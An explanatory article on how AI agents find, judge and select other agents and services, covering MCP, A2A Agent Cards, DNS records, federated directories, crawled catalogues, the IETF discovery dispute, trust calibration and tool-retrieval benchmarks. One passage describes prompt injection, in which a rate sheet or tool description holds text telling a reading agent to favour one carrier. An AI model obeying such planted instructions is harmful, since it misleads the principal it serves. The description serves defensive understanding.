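# How AI agents and ordinary online services find, assess and govern one another

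## What an agent needs to know before it relies on another

An AI agent is a program that plans and takes actions towards a goal with some independence. Most agents now run on a large language model. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the program uses the model to plan, acts on an outside tool or service, observes the result, and starts again. The model generates the steps during the work, whereas a programmer writes a conventional program's steps in advance. This makes agents suited to jobs that nobody could specify completely, but also harder to predict.

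Many jobs require something an agent cannot do alone, so agents hand tasks to other software, some of it belonging to organisations they have never dealt with. The counterpart may be another agent or a conventional service, which is software with a fixed interface and specified behaviour. A payment or booking API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs) is a conventional service. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and an operator is the party that runs an agent or a service and is responsible for it.

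Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent must book refrigerated transport. The hospital is the principal, and if it rents the agent from a software firm, that firm is the operator. The candidates are an established freight agent, a new freight agent and a conventional booking API. An undetected failure costs the hospital $400. The purchasing agent can check a booking for $20. A check catches 90% of failures, which the hospital then repairs at no further cost. These figures are invented and exclude the freight charge. The purchasing agent must decide which candidate to use and whether to pay for the check.

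### Two kinds of counterpart and how they fail

Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. It standardizes how an outside server lists its functions, how an application running on a language model calls them or requests data, and how the server returns the result. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results without custom code for each pairing. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it.

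A2A is already used in production in supply chains and financial services, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation hosts both protocols and has an interest in their success. Its announcement gives no figures for how often delegated tasks go wrong.

If no refrigerated truck is free on Thursday, a well-built booking API returns an error, and the purchasing agent can try Friday or another carrier. A freight agent may also return an error, or it may confirm a booking for an unrefrigerated van. Language models sometimes produce plausible but incorrect output, and Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that the damage grows when a program acts on it. A wrong sentence becomes a wrong payment or a corrupted database, and then an input to the next service in the chain. They argue from the architecture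 of these systems and do not give a measured error rate. Conventional services can also fail without returning an error. An API can accept a well-formed booking for the wrong day, or sell space that an out-of-date database lists as free. But the API's operator has specified its correct behaviour, and a tester can write test cases for it and run them.

Agents can also change without notice. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent does not have to announce the change or give it a version number. The agent's success rate can rise or fall while its address, message format and Agent Card stay the same. By contrast, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers released a new version of their specification in July, dropping the opening handshake on which older software depended, they also adopted a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing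 it. Every request now carries the version number of the specification it was written for.

An agent also takes in text while it works, some of it from strangers. A carrier's rate sheet might contain a line telling any program that reads it to prefer that carrier. A freight agent might follow that instruction, whereas a booking API would only store it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Programmers can usually fix injection flaws in conventional software by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of words. A tool's description of itself can also contain such an instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and says that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

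A caller has little chance of seeing any of this from outside. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists it as a privacy benefit that A2A agents are opaque to one another, and this opacity does help a company protect its methods. But it also means the purchasing agent cannot see which model the freight agent runs or what that agent has just read. The purchasing agent cannot tell from the protocol which kind of counterpart it faces either, since an operator can run a language model behind an ordinary-looking MCP tool.

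### Three questions inside "trust"

Deciding whether to trust the freight agent means assessing its capability, reliability and good faith. Capability is what it can do under stated conditions, such as arranging transport that stays between 2 and 8 °C for nine hours. Reliability is how often it succeeds in actual use. Good faith means carrying out the task as agreed even where its operator would gain by something else. A program can act in good faith without having anything like an intention. Its good faith depends on whose interests the operator built it to serve, and on who else can slip instructions into its input.

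A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. The new freight agent may be capable but have no record. The established one may consistently deliver on time while steering the hospital towards a sister company's more expensive trucks. The booking API may be reliable and honest but unable to accept a delivery split between two sites.

Philosophers make much the same distinctions about trust between people. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) quotes Onora O'Neill's account of appropriate trust as reasonable reliance on another's "goodwill, competence, and reliability". In the engineering literature, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of how people come to rely on machines, instead names three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does),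 process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance covers both ability and reliability.

When delegating, an agent needs different evidence for another agent's ability and its reliability. One good test can show that an agent is able to book a refrigerated truck, but only repeated use shows how often it does so. Even a good test record doesn't settle the present case. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, give the example of a system with 99% accuracy in testing. A user can't tell from that figure whether the case at hand is the one in a hundred that goes wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. Good faith is even harder to establish from a record, since an operator who means to cheat can behave impeccably until a booking is worth cheating on.

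### Calibration

From here on, trust means one party's estimate that another will do a given task as agreed, shown in how much the first party relies on the second or checks it. Lee and See distinguish more sharply between trust, which they treat as an attitude, and reliance, which they treat as a behaviour. A person may trust a machine and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is too much trouble. A 1994 study described by Mehrotra and colleagues supports this distinction. Information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Both an agent's estimate and what the agent does with it are therefore worth examining.

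Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is over-trust. They call trust that falls short "distrust", but "under-trust" is clearer because distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted, as Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. In an experiment with 1,485 participants, Scharowski and colleagues also found that answers to the most widely used trust questionnaire fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale.

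Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both done harm. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Cancro and colleagues report an estimate that pre-trial detention would have fallen by 41.9%, with no increase in crime, if judges had followed an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would fail to appear in court. This counterfactual estimate is weaker evidence than an actual accident, but under-trust rarely causes such visible failures, so its harms mostly have to be estimated.

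All these cases concern people who supervise machines. The definition also applies to agents that judge other agents, because it only compares an estimate with a fact, but the findings about human psychology may not apply to them.

Checking a booking can cost the hospital more than it saves. Let *p* be the probability that a booking fails. Without a check, the expected loss is 400*p* dollars. A check costs $20 and misses one failure in ten, so the expected cost with a check is 20 + 40*p* dollars. The two are equal when 360*p* = 20, a failure rate of about 5.6%, and the check saves money only above that rate. If one counterpart fails in 2% of bookings and another in 9%, the check is worth its $20 only for the second.

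| True failure rate | Expected loss, no check | Expected loss, with check | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.00 | $20.80 | $12.80 |
| 9% | $36.00 | $23.60 | $12.40 |

A credulous purchasing agent puts both counterparts at 2% and checks neither, while a cautious one puts both at 9% and checks every booking. Each is right about one counterpart and off by seven percentage points on the other. The credulous agent wastes $12.40 on each booking with the worse counterpart, and the cautious agent wastes $12.80 on each booking with the better one. If the bookings divide evenly, the cautious agent costs the hospital slightly more, though an auditor would probably prefer it. These figures also leave out the possibility that the cautious agent refuses the better carrier altogether and pays more elsewhere.

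An agent can have the right level of trust in a counterpart and still have good reason to check it. If an undetected failure cost $40,000, the check would be worth its cost at any failure rate above about 0.06%, and the purchasing agent should check both counterparts however highly it rated them. The decision to check depends on the stakes as well as the estimated failure rate, whereas calibration concerns only the estimate.

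The credulous agent and the cautious agent also share a fault that Lee and See call poor resolution, which means that their estimates do not distinguish good counterparts from bad ones. Lee and See also describe two kinds of specificity. Trust with high functional specificity varies by function, so a freight agent could earn a high estimate for local deliveries and a low one for carrying frozen goods across a border. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as the system's capability changes, while less specific trust reflects only the long-run average.

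### What a large population changes

How hard it is to judge another agent depends on who chose the candidates. Jimenez and colleagues sort the ways of finding agents by who controls the set: a software provider that bundles its own, an administrator on a company network, a known business partner, a consortium whose members have signed agreements, or nobody, when an agent searches the open internet. In the first four cases somebody has already done part of the judging, but in an open search the purchasing agent has to do it all.

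In a large population, an agent may deal with any one counterpart only a few times, too few to judge its reliability well. An agent that fails in 9% of bookings will still complete ten in a row without a failure about 39% of the time, while one that fails in 2% will do so about 82% of the time. A clean run of ten is therefore only about twice as likely from the better agent. People in this position fall back on indirect evidence. Lee and See note that reputation, gossip and formal roles shape trust in people one has never met. For example, we trust an engineer because of the education and regulation behind the title. Agents need some equivalent, and its value depends on how hard it is to fake.

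An agent's track record is easier to fake when new identities are easy to register, because an operator whose agent has a bad record can drop the name and return under a new one. The new freight agent in the example has an empty record, so it could be an honest start-up or an agent that failed last year under another name. If callers assume the worst, honest newcomers never get the bookings they need to prove themselves.

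Even a long record can become out of date. Three hundred successful bookings are evidence about the model and the software that handled them, and the operator may have replaced either last week. The protocols that connect agents also change. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July release as the fifth version of the MCP specification. A caller that discards its records at every update will have to keep assessing agents from scratch, but one that keeps them all at full weight will over-trust any agent that has got worse. It is more sensible to give records from before an update less weight. How much less depends on how much the update changed, which the caller usually cannot see.

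Finally, agents with different names and operators may run on the same model. If the purchasing agent asks three freight agents whether a shipment needs a customs certificate and gets the same answer from each, it may have learned no more than it would have from asking one. Such agents can also fail together (correlated failure), so spreading bookings across several of them protects the hospital less than if they failed independently.

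## How agents and services describe themselves and are found

The hospital's purchasing agent was comparing three candidates it already knew about. Normally, an agent must first find candidates and learn enough about each to contact it. Engineers call this step discovery, and no single standard covers it. In a July 2026 survey written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardizes the internet's protocols, Jimenez and colleagues, five engineers at Ericsson, compared fifteen approaches. The survey is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months, and many of the designs it covers have no firmer status.

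### Five components and five settings

Jimenez and colleagues divide discovery into five components. Lookup finds a candidate and produces a pointer to it. The name is a stable label for the candidate, such as a domain name. The description lists what the candidate does, where to reach it, which protocols it supports and how a caller logs in. Trust covers how to establish that the name and description are genuine. This is much narrower than estimating whether a freight agent will deliver, because a bad carrier can have a genuine description. Interaction is the protocol for the work itself.

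Most designs supply only some of the components. A2A's Agent Card combines lookup and description, for example, while the DNS-AID proposal combines lookup and name. An engineer therefore can't simply swap one for the other, and a working system usually needs several designs.

The survey's five use cases differ in who controls the set of candidates and in what information the searching agent starts with. With a curated set, the agent starts with a list that came with the application. In a local context, such as the hospital's own network, it can consult the administrator's settings or query the network directly. Jakab and Brockners (2026), in *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery*, describe how to query the network with multicast DNS, which office printers already use. The agent sends its query to every device on the local link, and any device that offers the service responds, so the agent doesn't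 need a host name in advance.

An agent looking for a known partner has the partner's domain name but no information about what the partner offers. In a federated consortium, members pass queries between their directories. Jimenez and colleagues give the example of a supply-chain group whose logistics agents can find one another without being publicly visible. In free-form search, the agent has only a description of the job. An agent it finds may refer it to others, so the set of candidates can grow during the task.

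### Files at a known web address

By convention, web addresses whose path begins with `/.well-known/` hold information about a whole site, so a program that knows a domain name can work out where to look. IETF's *RFC 9727* uses this convention for ordinary online services. An operator publishes a list of its APIs at `/.well-known/api-catalog`, and a client that fetches that address receives labelled links to each API and its documentation. The operator of the refrigerated-booking API could publish such a list today. The standard was not written with agents in mind, but an agent can read the list as well as any other program.

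A2A applies the same idea to agents. The operator places an Agent Card at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A shortened card for the established freight agent, with an invented company and domain, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Coldhaul freight agent",
  "description": "Books refrigerated road transport.",
  "version": "4.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.coldhaul.example/a2a",
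      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-refrigerated",
      "name": "Book a refrigerated truck",
      "description": "Holds 2 to 8 °C for up to 12 hours.",
      "tags": ["freight", "refrigerated"]
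    }
  ]
}
```

The field names can be misleading. `capabilities` refers to protocol features such as streaming, according to the A2A Project's guide to discovery. The `skills` field describes what the freight agent can do for a customer, mostly in free text that its operator wrote.

Suppose the purchasing agent has the carrier's domain name from an old invoice. The lookup then runs as follows:

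1. The purchasing agent asks the domain name system (DNS) for the network address of `coldhaul.example`.
2. It requests `https://coldhaul.example/.well-known/agent-card.json` and receives the card.
3. It compares the listed skill with the job, which needs 2 to 8 °C for nine hours, and checks that it can use the protocol on offer.
4. It sees that the freight agent requires an access token and obtains one.
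5. It sends a first message to the address under `supportedInterfaces`, asking for a truck on Thursday. The freight agent replies directly or opens a task with its own identifier, which the purchasing agent can follow until the booking is complete.

The fourth step can stop an automatic lookup because A2A clients must obtain their credentials outside the protocol (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*). If the hospital has no account with the carrier, a person may have to open one before the two programs can do business.

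A card also doesn't help a caller that has never heard of the carrier. The owner of a personal website likewise found that its API catalogue only helped agents that had already found the site, as described in *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*. The basic A2A design also assumes one agent per host, but Jimenez and colleagues report that A2A now lets a host with several agents list them in an api-catalog file, with a link to each card.

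Even a fixed address can change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A changed the file's name from `agent.json` on 30 July 2025, but Singh and colleagues still gave the old name that October. A client that follows the old instructions gets a "not found" error and may treat the carrier as having no agent. Jimenez and colleagues report that other groups have applied to register addresses of their own, `agents.json`, `ai.txt` and `/.well-known/ai`, without submitting real specifications for any of them.

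### Records in the domain name system

Several groups propose putting the first pointer to an agent in DNS, because nearly every lookup on the internet already passes through it. In DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery), an operator publishes records under the label `_agents` in its own domain. The carrier, for example, might publish its booking agent at `_booking._agents.coldhaul.example`. A client that queries that name gets back a service-binding record, an existing type of DNS record that gives the server to connect to and settings such as the port. The client can then connect or fetch a fuller description. DNS-AID requires no change to DNS, and it can use signed DNS records, which already exist, to protect answers from tampering.

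A rival proposal, Agent Identity and Discovery (AID), puts less into DNS, with one short text record at `_agent.<domain>` that gives the agent's address, its protocol and a hint about how to log in. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) explains that a fuller record saves the client a request or two, while a shorter one is easier to run and leaves frequently changing details in one place. Agent Community maintains AID, so it has a stake in this choice, but its comparison of DNS with well-known files applies to both proposals. Unlike a well-known file, a DNS record doesn't require the operator to run a web server, which suits agents that communicate by other means.

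DNS requires an exact name, so a client can look up `_booking._agents.coldhaul.example` but can't search for domains that have an agent that books refrigerated trucks. DNS-AID and AID therefore fit the known-partner and local settings, but don't help with free-form search. They also leave out agents whose operators have no domain. The two proposals use different labels, `_agents` and `_agent`, so a client that supports only one will miss agents published under the other.

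### A central registry

Searching by what a service does requires an index, and the simplest index is one that everybody shares. The software industry tried this with UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), which IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched in 2000. A company registered its web services with one of a few operators, which copied entries to one another. Each entry gave contact details, standard industry codes and a pointer to a technical description of the interface. Businesses were meant to find new suppliers in the directory and connect to them with little human effort.

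IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which by then ran the public UDDI directory, closed it in January 2006 and said it had met its goals. Critics had long complained that many entries were tests or had broken links. Companies kept using UDDI software for internal directories, where an administrator knew the services and could correct the entries.

MCP by itself gives a client no way to find tool servers, so a developer normally enters their addresses by hand. The MCP Registry collects descriptions of publicly available servers in one place. Singh and colleagues describe how a publisher submits an entry with a command-line program and logs in through GitHub, the code-hosting site. To use a name based on a domain, such as `com.microsoft`, the publisher must also place a code in that domain's DNS records. The registry stores only the description, which includes where to get or reach the server. The server's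 code is kept in the package repositories that developers already use.

Anyone can read the registry, but its designers didn't expect every agent to query it. A small number of client applications and private mirrors download and store the entries, then answer their own users' requests. This keeps the load on the registry low, but the stored copies can become outdated. If the booking API's operator offers an MCP server and later moves it, the purchasing agent may keep receiving the old address until the application or mirror it uses refreshes its copy.

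The MCP Registry keeps UDDI's idea of a shared list that points to services hosted elsewhere. It has stricter rules about who may use a name, although a publisher who controls a domain can still list a useless server under it. The more important difference is that a language model can often read an unfamiliar description and construct a suitable request, whereas a programmer who found a supplier through UDDI still had to write code for that supplier's interface. Agents could therefore make more use of such a list than UDDI's users did, but they gain nothing from a dead entry. The registry also covers only MCP servers, so the purchasing agent would not find either of the two freight agents there. It was still in preview in April 2026, according to Agent Community.

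### A federated directory

A group of organizations can instead run a directory jointly. Long before language models, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, specified a version of this called a "Directory Facilitator". Agents registered their services with it, and other agents searched it by type of service. One facilitator could pass a search on to other facilitators, up to a set depth. A registration could carry an expiry time, but the facilitator did not guarantee that entries were accurate. FIPA's agents also shared a message language and agreed vocabularies for describing services, so a search term was more likely to mean the same thing to the agent searching and the agent that had registered.

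AGNTCY, an open-source project that began at Cisco, has built the most complete federated directory that Jimenez and colleagues found. An operator describes its agent in a record that follows the Open Agentic Schema Framework. The record gives the agent's address and author, its field of business, and its skills, which the operator picks from a fixed hierarchy of more than 100 under 15 headings. A directory server stores the record and names it by its digest, a short code that the server computes from the record's exact contents. If anyone alters the record, the digest no longer matches, so a client can accept a copy from any server and check it.

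The servers divide the index among themselves through a distributed hash table based on Kademlia, a 2002 design by Petar Maymounkov and David Mazières. Each server and each key in the index has a long binary number. Kademlia defines the distance between two numbers as their bitwise exclusive-or, so numbers that agree in more of their leading bits are closer together. The servers closest to a key hold it. A server that doesn't hold the key refers the client to one that agrees with the key in at least one more leading bit, which roughly halves the number of servers left to search. A lookup among a million servers therefore takes at most about 20 steps (log₂ 1,000,000).

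A search uses this table twice. The purchasing agent first submits a skill and receives the digests of matching records. It then looks up which servers hold those records, fetches the records, and checks them against the digests. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cisco, stress that the table only helps searchers and providers find each other and does not index every attribute. The agent would have to filter by price or maximum journey time itself after fetching the records.

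The fixed hierarchy of skills is necessary because a hash table matches exact keys. "Refrigerated transport" and "cold-chain haulage" mean much the same thing but hash to unrelated numbers, so operators and searchers must choose the same term. The headings that Jimenez and colleagues mention, such as natural language processing, computer vision and advanced reasoning, describe what AI software does. They would not distinguish a freight agent from an insurance agent, so searchers would have to rely on the field of business given in the record.

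The directory also depends on others adopting its format. Jimenez and colleagues found that A2A, MCP and other systems had not adopted it, and that the directory did not index Agent Cards natively. Singh and colleagues mention modules that translate A2A and MCP data into AGNTCY's format so that the directory can include it. AGNTCY has kept the search by service and the links between directories from FIPA's facilitator, and has added records that a client can verify. The field as a whole did not keep FIPA's shared vocabulary.

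### Crawled catalogues

Web search engines build their own index by visiting sites, so sites do not have to register. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which Google announced with industry partners on 17 June 2026, applies this method to agents and tools. Operators publish catalogues on their own domains, registries crawl them, and agents query the registries.

*Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a May 2026 draft by Bu, Courtney and colleagues, describes how a freight carrier, for example, can make its agents and services findable. The carrier puts a file at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json` with an entry for each agent or service. Each entry contains an identifier built on the carrier's domain, a type, and either a link to a fuller description, such as an Agent Card, or a copy of it. The carrier can add two to five sample requests, such as "book a refrigerated truck for Thursday", which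 a registry uses to match entries to queries by meaning. A search for "cold-chain haulage" could then find the entry.

The purchasing agent sends the registry a description of the job in ordinary language and can add filters, for instance to restrict results to A2A agents. The registry returns a ranked list of entries, each with a score from 0 to 100. Both the established freight agent and the new one might appear. The draft forbids clients to treat the score as a rating of trust or safety, because it measures only how well an entry fits the query. The purchasing agent then fetches the carrier's Agent Card and continues as it would with a known partner. For a wider search, the agent can ask the registry to merge in answers from other registries, or it can query a list of registries itself.

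Many agents choose a tool by loading the description of every available tool into the language model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. This works for twenty tools but not for a million. Moving the search out of the model solves this problem. Version 0.91 of the *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), dated 26 August, keeps this rationale. It recasts the entries in JSON-LD, a linked-data format that lets a publisher add terms from other vocabularies, while keeping existing entries valid. For example, a freight association could define a term for temperature range, and registries that recognized the term could index it.

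Hardly anyone had published a catalogue by the end of July. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports that of 37,751 reachable domains from a list of companies that offer APIs, nine had a catalogue, or about one in 4,200. The share across the whole web is probably lower, since companies with APIs have more reason than most to publish a catalogue. None of the nine catalogues fully conformed to the specifications. Two failed partly because ARD's designers changed the identifier prefix after the companies had copied the old one.

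The check also found little sign of a network. Operators can advertise a catalogue through DNS, but no domain in the check did so. The four registries that API Evangelist queried referred clients only to other indexes run by the same operator, and no agent was querying any of the four unless a developer had connected it by hand. These results date from about six weeks after the announcement, so they are weak evidence of how ARD will turn out. They do show a difficulty that UDDI also had, which is that operators gain little from publishing until agents are searching, while agents have little to find until then.

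ARD and AGNTCY's directory could work together. AGNTCY (2026) presents its directory as a lower layer that stores and routes records, which clients would search through ARD. AGNTCY would benefit if others built on its system, but the proposal is technically reasonable because Bu and colleagues let registries use a distributed hash table behind the search interface.

### The dispute over Internet-wide discovery

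The IETF first considered a proposal for a broad group, Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN), which would have dealt with agents, computing tasks and other services. Its introductory slides, *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, gave as a main use case an agent looking for another agent "with specific capabilities". Participants discussed the proposal for about 120 minutes in Vienna on 21 July 2026 and showed little agreement on this aim.

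According to the IETF's meeting notes (2026), Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to exclude discovery across the whole internet because he considered it unsolvable. He thought discovery inside one organization could be solved, largely with directory protocols that companies already use. Eric Rescorla agreed that internet scale was "not plausible" and called it a totally different problem from discovery within an organization. He had complained earlier in the chat that the group planned to solve the easy part, which maps onto DNS, and had no plan for anything difficult. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a request such as finding an MRI scan.

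The notes don't record a full argument for "unsolvable", but the difficulty is that a request for refrigerated transport, unlike a domain name, does not determine which server has the answer. A client must therefore either ask every server or rely on an index, and whoever runs the index decides what goes in and in what order. Web search engines show that such an index can work at enormous scale, but they did not achieve this through a common search protocol, and a person usually looks over the results before acting on them. Rosenberg's objection is therefore convincing against an open protocol that finds the right agent without any trusted index, but much weaker against ARD, which assumes that companies will run competing indexes. Toerless Eckert suggested a similar approach at the meeting, which was to gather the data into one large database and put an AI system in front of it to answer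 complex questions.

Others thought a narrow scope would leave out what mattered. Muhammad Usama Sardar argued that the group should cover trust, since some agents on the open internet might be malicious. Jari Arkko, a co-author of the survey, warned against choosing a simple task just to get a charter approved, but he also thought the realistic target was discovery from a known and trusted party.

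By August the group had been renamed Discovery of Agents With Names, which kept the abbreviation. The draft charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), limited discovery to a local network, a single organization, or "between organizations". Roman Danyliw, one of the IETF's reviewers, blocked the draft on 31 August. According to the IETF ballot page, he asked how "between organizations" differed from the internet.

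The charter that the IETF approved on 22 October 2026, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), answers him by requiring an existing relationship. Its third setting covers cooperating parties that have a trust relationship and communicate over the public internet. For instance, a customer could ask for all the agents of example.org. The group will define the minimum public information about an agent, such as its type, address, protocols and services, and a standard way to obtain that information. It will consider DNS and multicast DNS as a basis, and it must protect the information from alteration in transit.

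The charter excludes open-ended search, matching by meaning, ranking, and choosing an agent by capability. It also excludes catalogues of capabilities, indexing of the wider internet, the management of agents' identities, and methods for evaluating trust. A later charter may add any of these. The approved text is broader than the August draft in one respect. It no longer excludes registering with directory servers or discovering such servers, and a client may now discover a catalogue as a step towards finding an agent.

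The future standard should make it easier for the hospital to ask a carrier it already works with which agents the carrier runs. It will not help the purchasing agent find an unfamiliar carrier for Thursday. It also will not arrive soon, since the milestones proposed in August set December 2027 as the date for completing the protocol specification.

### Incompatible, unconnected and out-of-date entries

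No approach in the survey suits all five settings. The table gives Jimenez and colleagues' ratings for six of the designs described above. ARD is missing because the survey did not include it, and the MCP row refers to servers that a developer has configured by hand.

| Design | Settings it was designed for | Settings it serves with limitations |
|---|---|---|
| api-catalog | Known partner, local context, curated set | Free-form search, federated consortium |
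| A2A Agent Card | Known partner | None |
| MCP | Curated set | Local context |
| DNS-AID and AID | Known partner, local context | None |
| AGNTCY directory | Free-form search, federated consortium | None |

An agent that works in several settings has to combine designs that describe services differently. An Agent Card, an MCP tool description and an AGNTCY record may describe the same booking service in different fields and terms, and Jimenez and colleagues found no common mapping between them. At the time of the survey, the Agentic AI Foundation had announced a format that would merge the A2A and MCP cards, but nobody had published a specification for it. An ARD catalogue partly avoids the problem because it can list any type of description without translating it. The purchasing agent can then find all three candidates with one query, but must still understand each format to compare them.

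Directories can't readily exchange entries either. AGNTCY's servers share a hash table, while another proposal, the Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol, links directories whose operators have explicitly agreed to trust one another. The two use different types of names and spread updates in different ways. If the hospital's consortium chose one and the carrier's chose the other, neither could find the other's agents until somebody built a bridge between the two systems.

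Directory entries go out of date partly because keeping them current adds processing load. A client that fetched an Agent Card last month gets no notice when the operator changes it. Some directories reduce the problem by giving each registration a lifetime and deleting it unless the agent renews it. With a lifetime of one day, a dead agent can stay listed for up to a day, and a directory of a million agents must process at least about 12 renewals a second. Cutting the lifetime to an hour raises that to about 278 a second. Renewal shows that some program is still running at the registered address, but not that the operator still uses the same model.

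## How one candidate is chosen from many

A search for refrigerated transport may return hundreds of agents and services, and the purchasing agent needs only one. It usually can't read every description and pick the best, because there is too much text. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolRet, a benchmark built from 43,215 tools. Their descriptions average about 175 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text), or about 7.5 million tokens in all, which is more than almost any model can take in at once.

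Models also make more mistakes as a list of tools grows, long before it fills their context window. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models each became about ten percentage points less accurate at finding the right tool as the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. Systems with large catalogues therefore narrow the list in stages and show the language model only the final few candidates.

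### From a task to a shortlist

The purchasing agent first turns its task into a query. It leaves out details that don't help find a carrier, such as a delivery address or a person to notify, and searches for something like "refrigerated road transport, 2 to 8 °C, nine hours". If the job also needs a customs certificate, it writes a second query for that.

The search engine then compares the query with the descriptions in its index. Keyword methods such as BM25, a standard scoring formula, look for the query's words in each description and give rare words more weight. They work well for exact names but miss a carrier that advertises "cold-chain haulage". To catch such cases, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The engine measures how closely the query's vector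 **q** and a description's vector **d** agree by their cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so only their direction affects the result. With vectors of just two numbers, a query at (2, 1) has a similarity of 1 with a description at (4, 2) and 0.8 with one at (1, 2). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. An engine can also combine methods, for example by adding weighted keyword and embedding scores.

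Next, the engine or the agent removes candidates that break a hard constraint, such as a temperature range, a price limit or a protocol that the agent can't use. Similarity is a poor test of these constraints, because descriptions of a truck that holds 2 to 8 °C and one that holds −20 °C may have very similar vectors. Filtering works better before the list is shortened. If one carrier in ten can run on Thursday, a shortlist of 20 made without checking the date will contain about two usable carriers.

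Another useful filter is whether the candidate runs at all. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a test of 400 MCP servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, and 37.5% never started. The sample consisted of packages that users run on their own machines, so these percentages may differ for services hosted by an operator.

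A reranker then ranks the remaining candidates. This model processes the query and one description together, so it can detect that a carrier offers refrigeration only for local trips. But it has to run once for every candidate, while an embedding model can process all the descriptions in advance. *MagicSelector* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a first stage that should miss as few suitable candidates as possible, followed by a second that can be precise because fewer candidates remain.

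Finally, the language model reads the shortlist and chooses a candidate, or searches again if none fits. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes a system in which a repeated query returns the next-best tools, leaving out those the agent already has.

### Choosing by expected value

Up to this point, the system has mostly measured how well a description fits the request. The purchasing agent should book the candidate with the highest expected value:

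EV = *pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *V* is what a successful delivery is worth to the hospital, *c* is the price, and *L* is any further loss if the delivery fails. In the earlier example, an undetected failure cost the hospital $400. Suppose $300 of this was the lost value of the delivery and $100 was the cost of disposing of spoiled goods, so *V* is 300 and *L* is 100. The other figures below are also invented.

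| Candidate | Cosine similarity | Probability of success | Price | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New freight agent | 0.93 | 91% | $180 | $84 |
| Established freight agent | 0.84 | 98% | $195 | $97 |
| Booking API | 0.71 | 98% | $205 | $87 |

The new freight agent is the worst choice of the three, even though it is the best textual match and the cheapest. It would have to charge $13 less to equal the established agent. If the hospital pays $20 to check the new agent's booking, however, that agent's expected value rises to $96.40, almost equal to the established agent's. The purchasing agent should therefore decide whether it would check each candidate's booking before comparing the candidates' expected values.

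Finding *p* is hard because no description supplies it. The agent has to estimate it, for instance from its own records of past bookings. An overall success rate may not be enough. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in business software and found success rates from 64% to 84%. Systems with similar overall accuracy differed sharply in cost and in their reliability in each business area.

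### How often search finds the right candidate

ToolRet pairs its tools with 7,615 queries and scores each ranked list by nDCG@10. Each correct tool in the first ten adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, where *i* is its position, and the total is divided by the total for a perfect list. If only one tool is correct, the list scores 100 on a 100-point scale when that tool is first, 50 when it is third and 0 when it is below tenth.

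NV-Embed-v1, the best embedding model that Shi and colleagues tested, averaged 33.8, compared with 22.3 for BM25. Reranking NV-Embed-v1's results with the best reranker raised the score only to 35.5, and another reranker lowered it to 28.9. Adding a sentence about the kind of tool required to each query raised NV-Embed-v1's score to 42.7. But GPT-4o wrote those sentences to match the correct tools, so an agent that doesn't already know which tools are correct would probably gain less.

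Poor retrieval also lowered the share of tasks completed. On one part of another benchmark, ToolBench, GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of tasks with tools a search model found, and 62.0% with tools the benchmark's designers selected.

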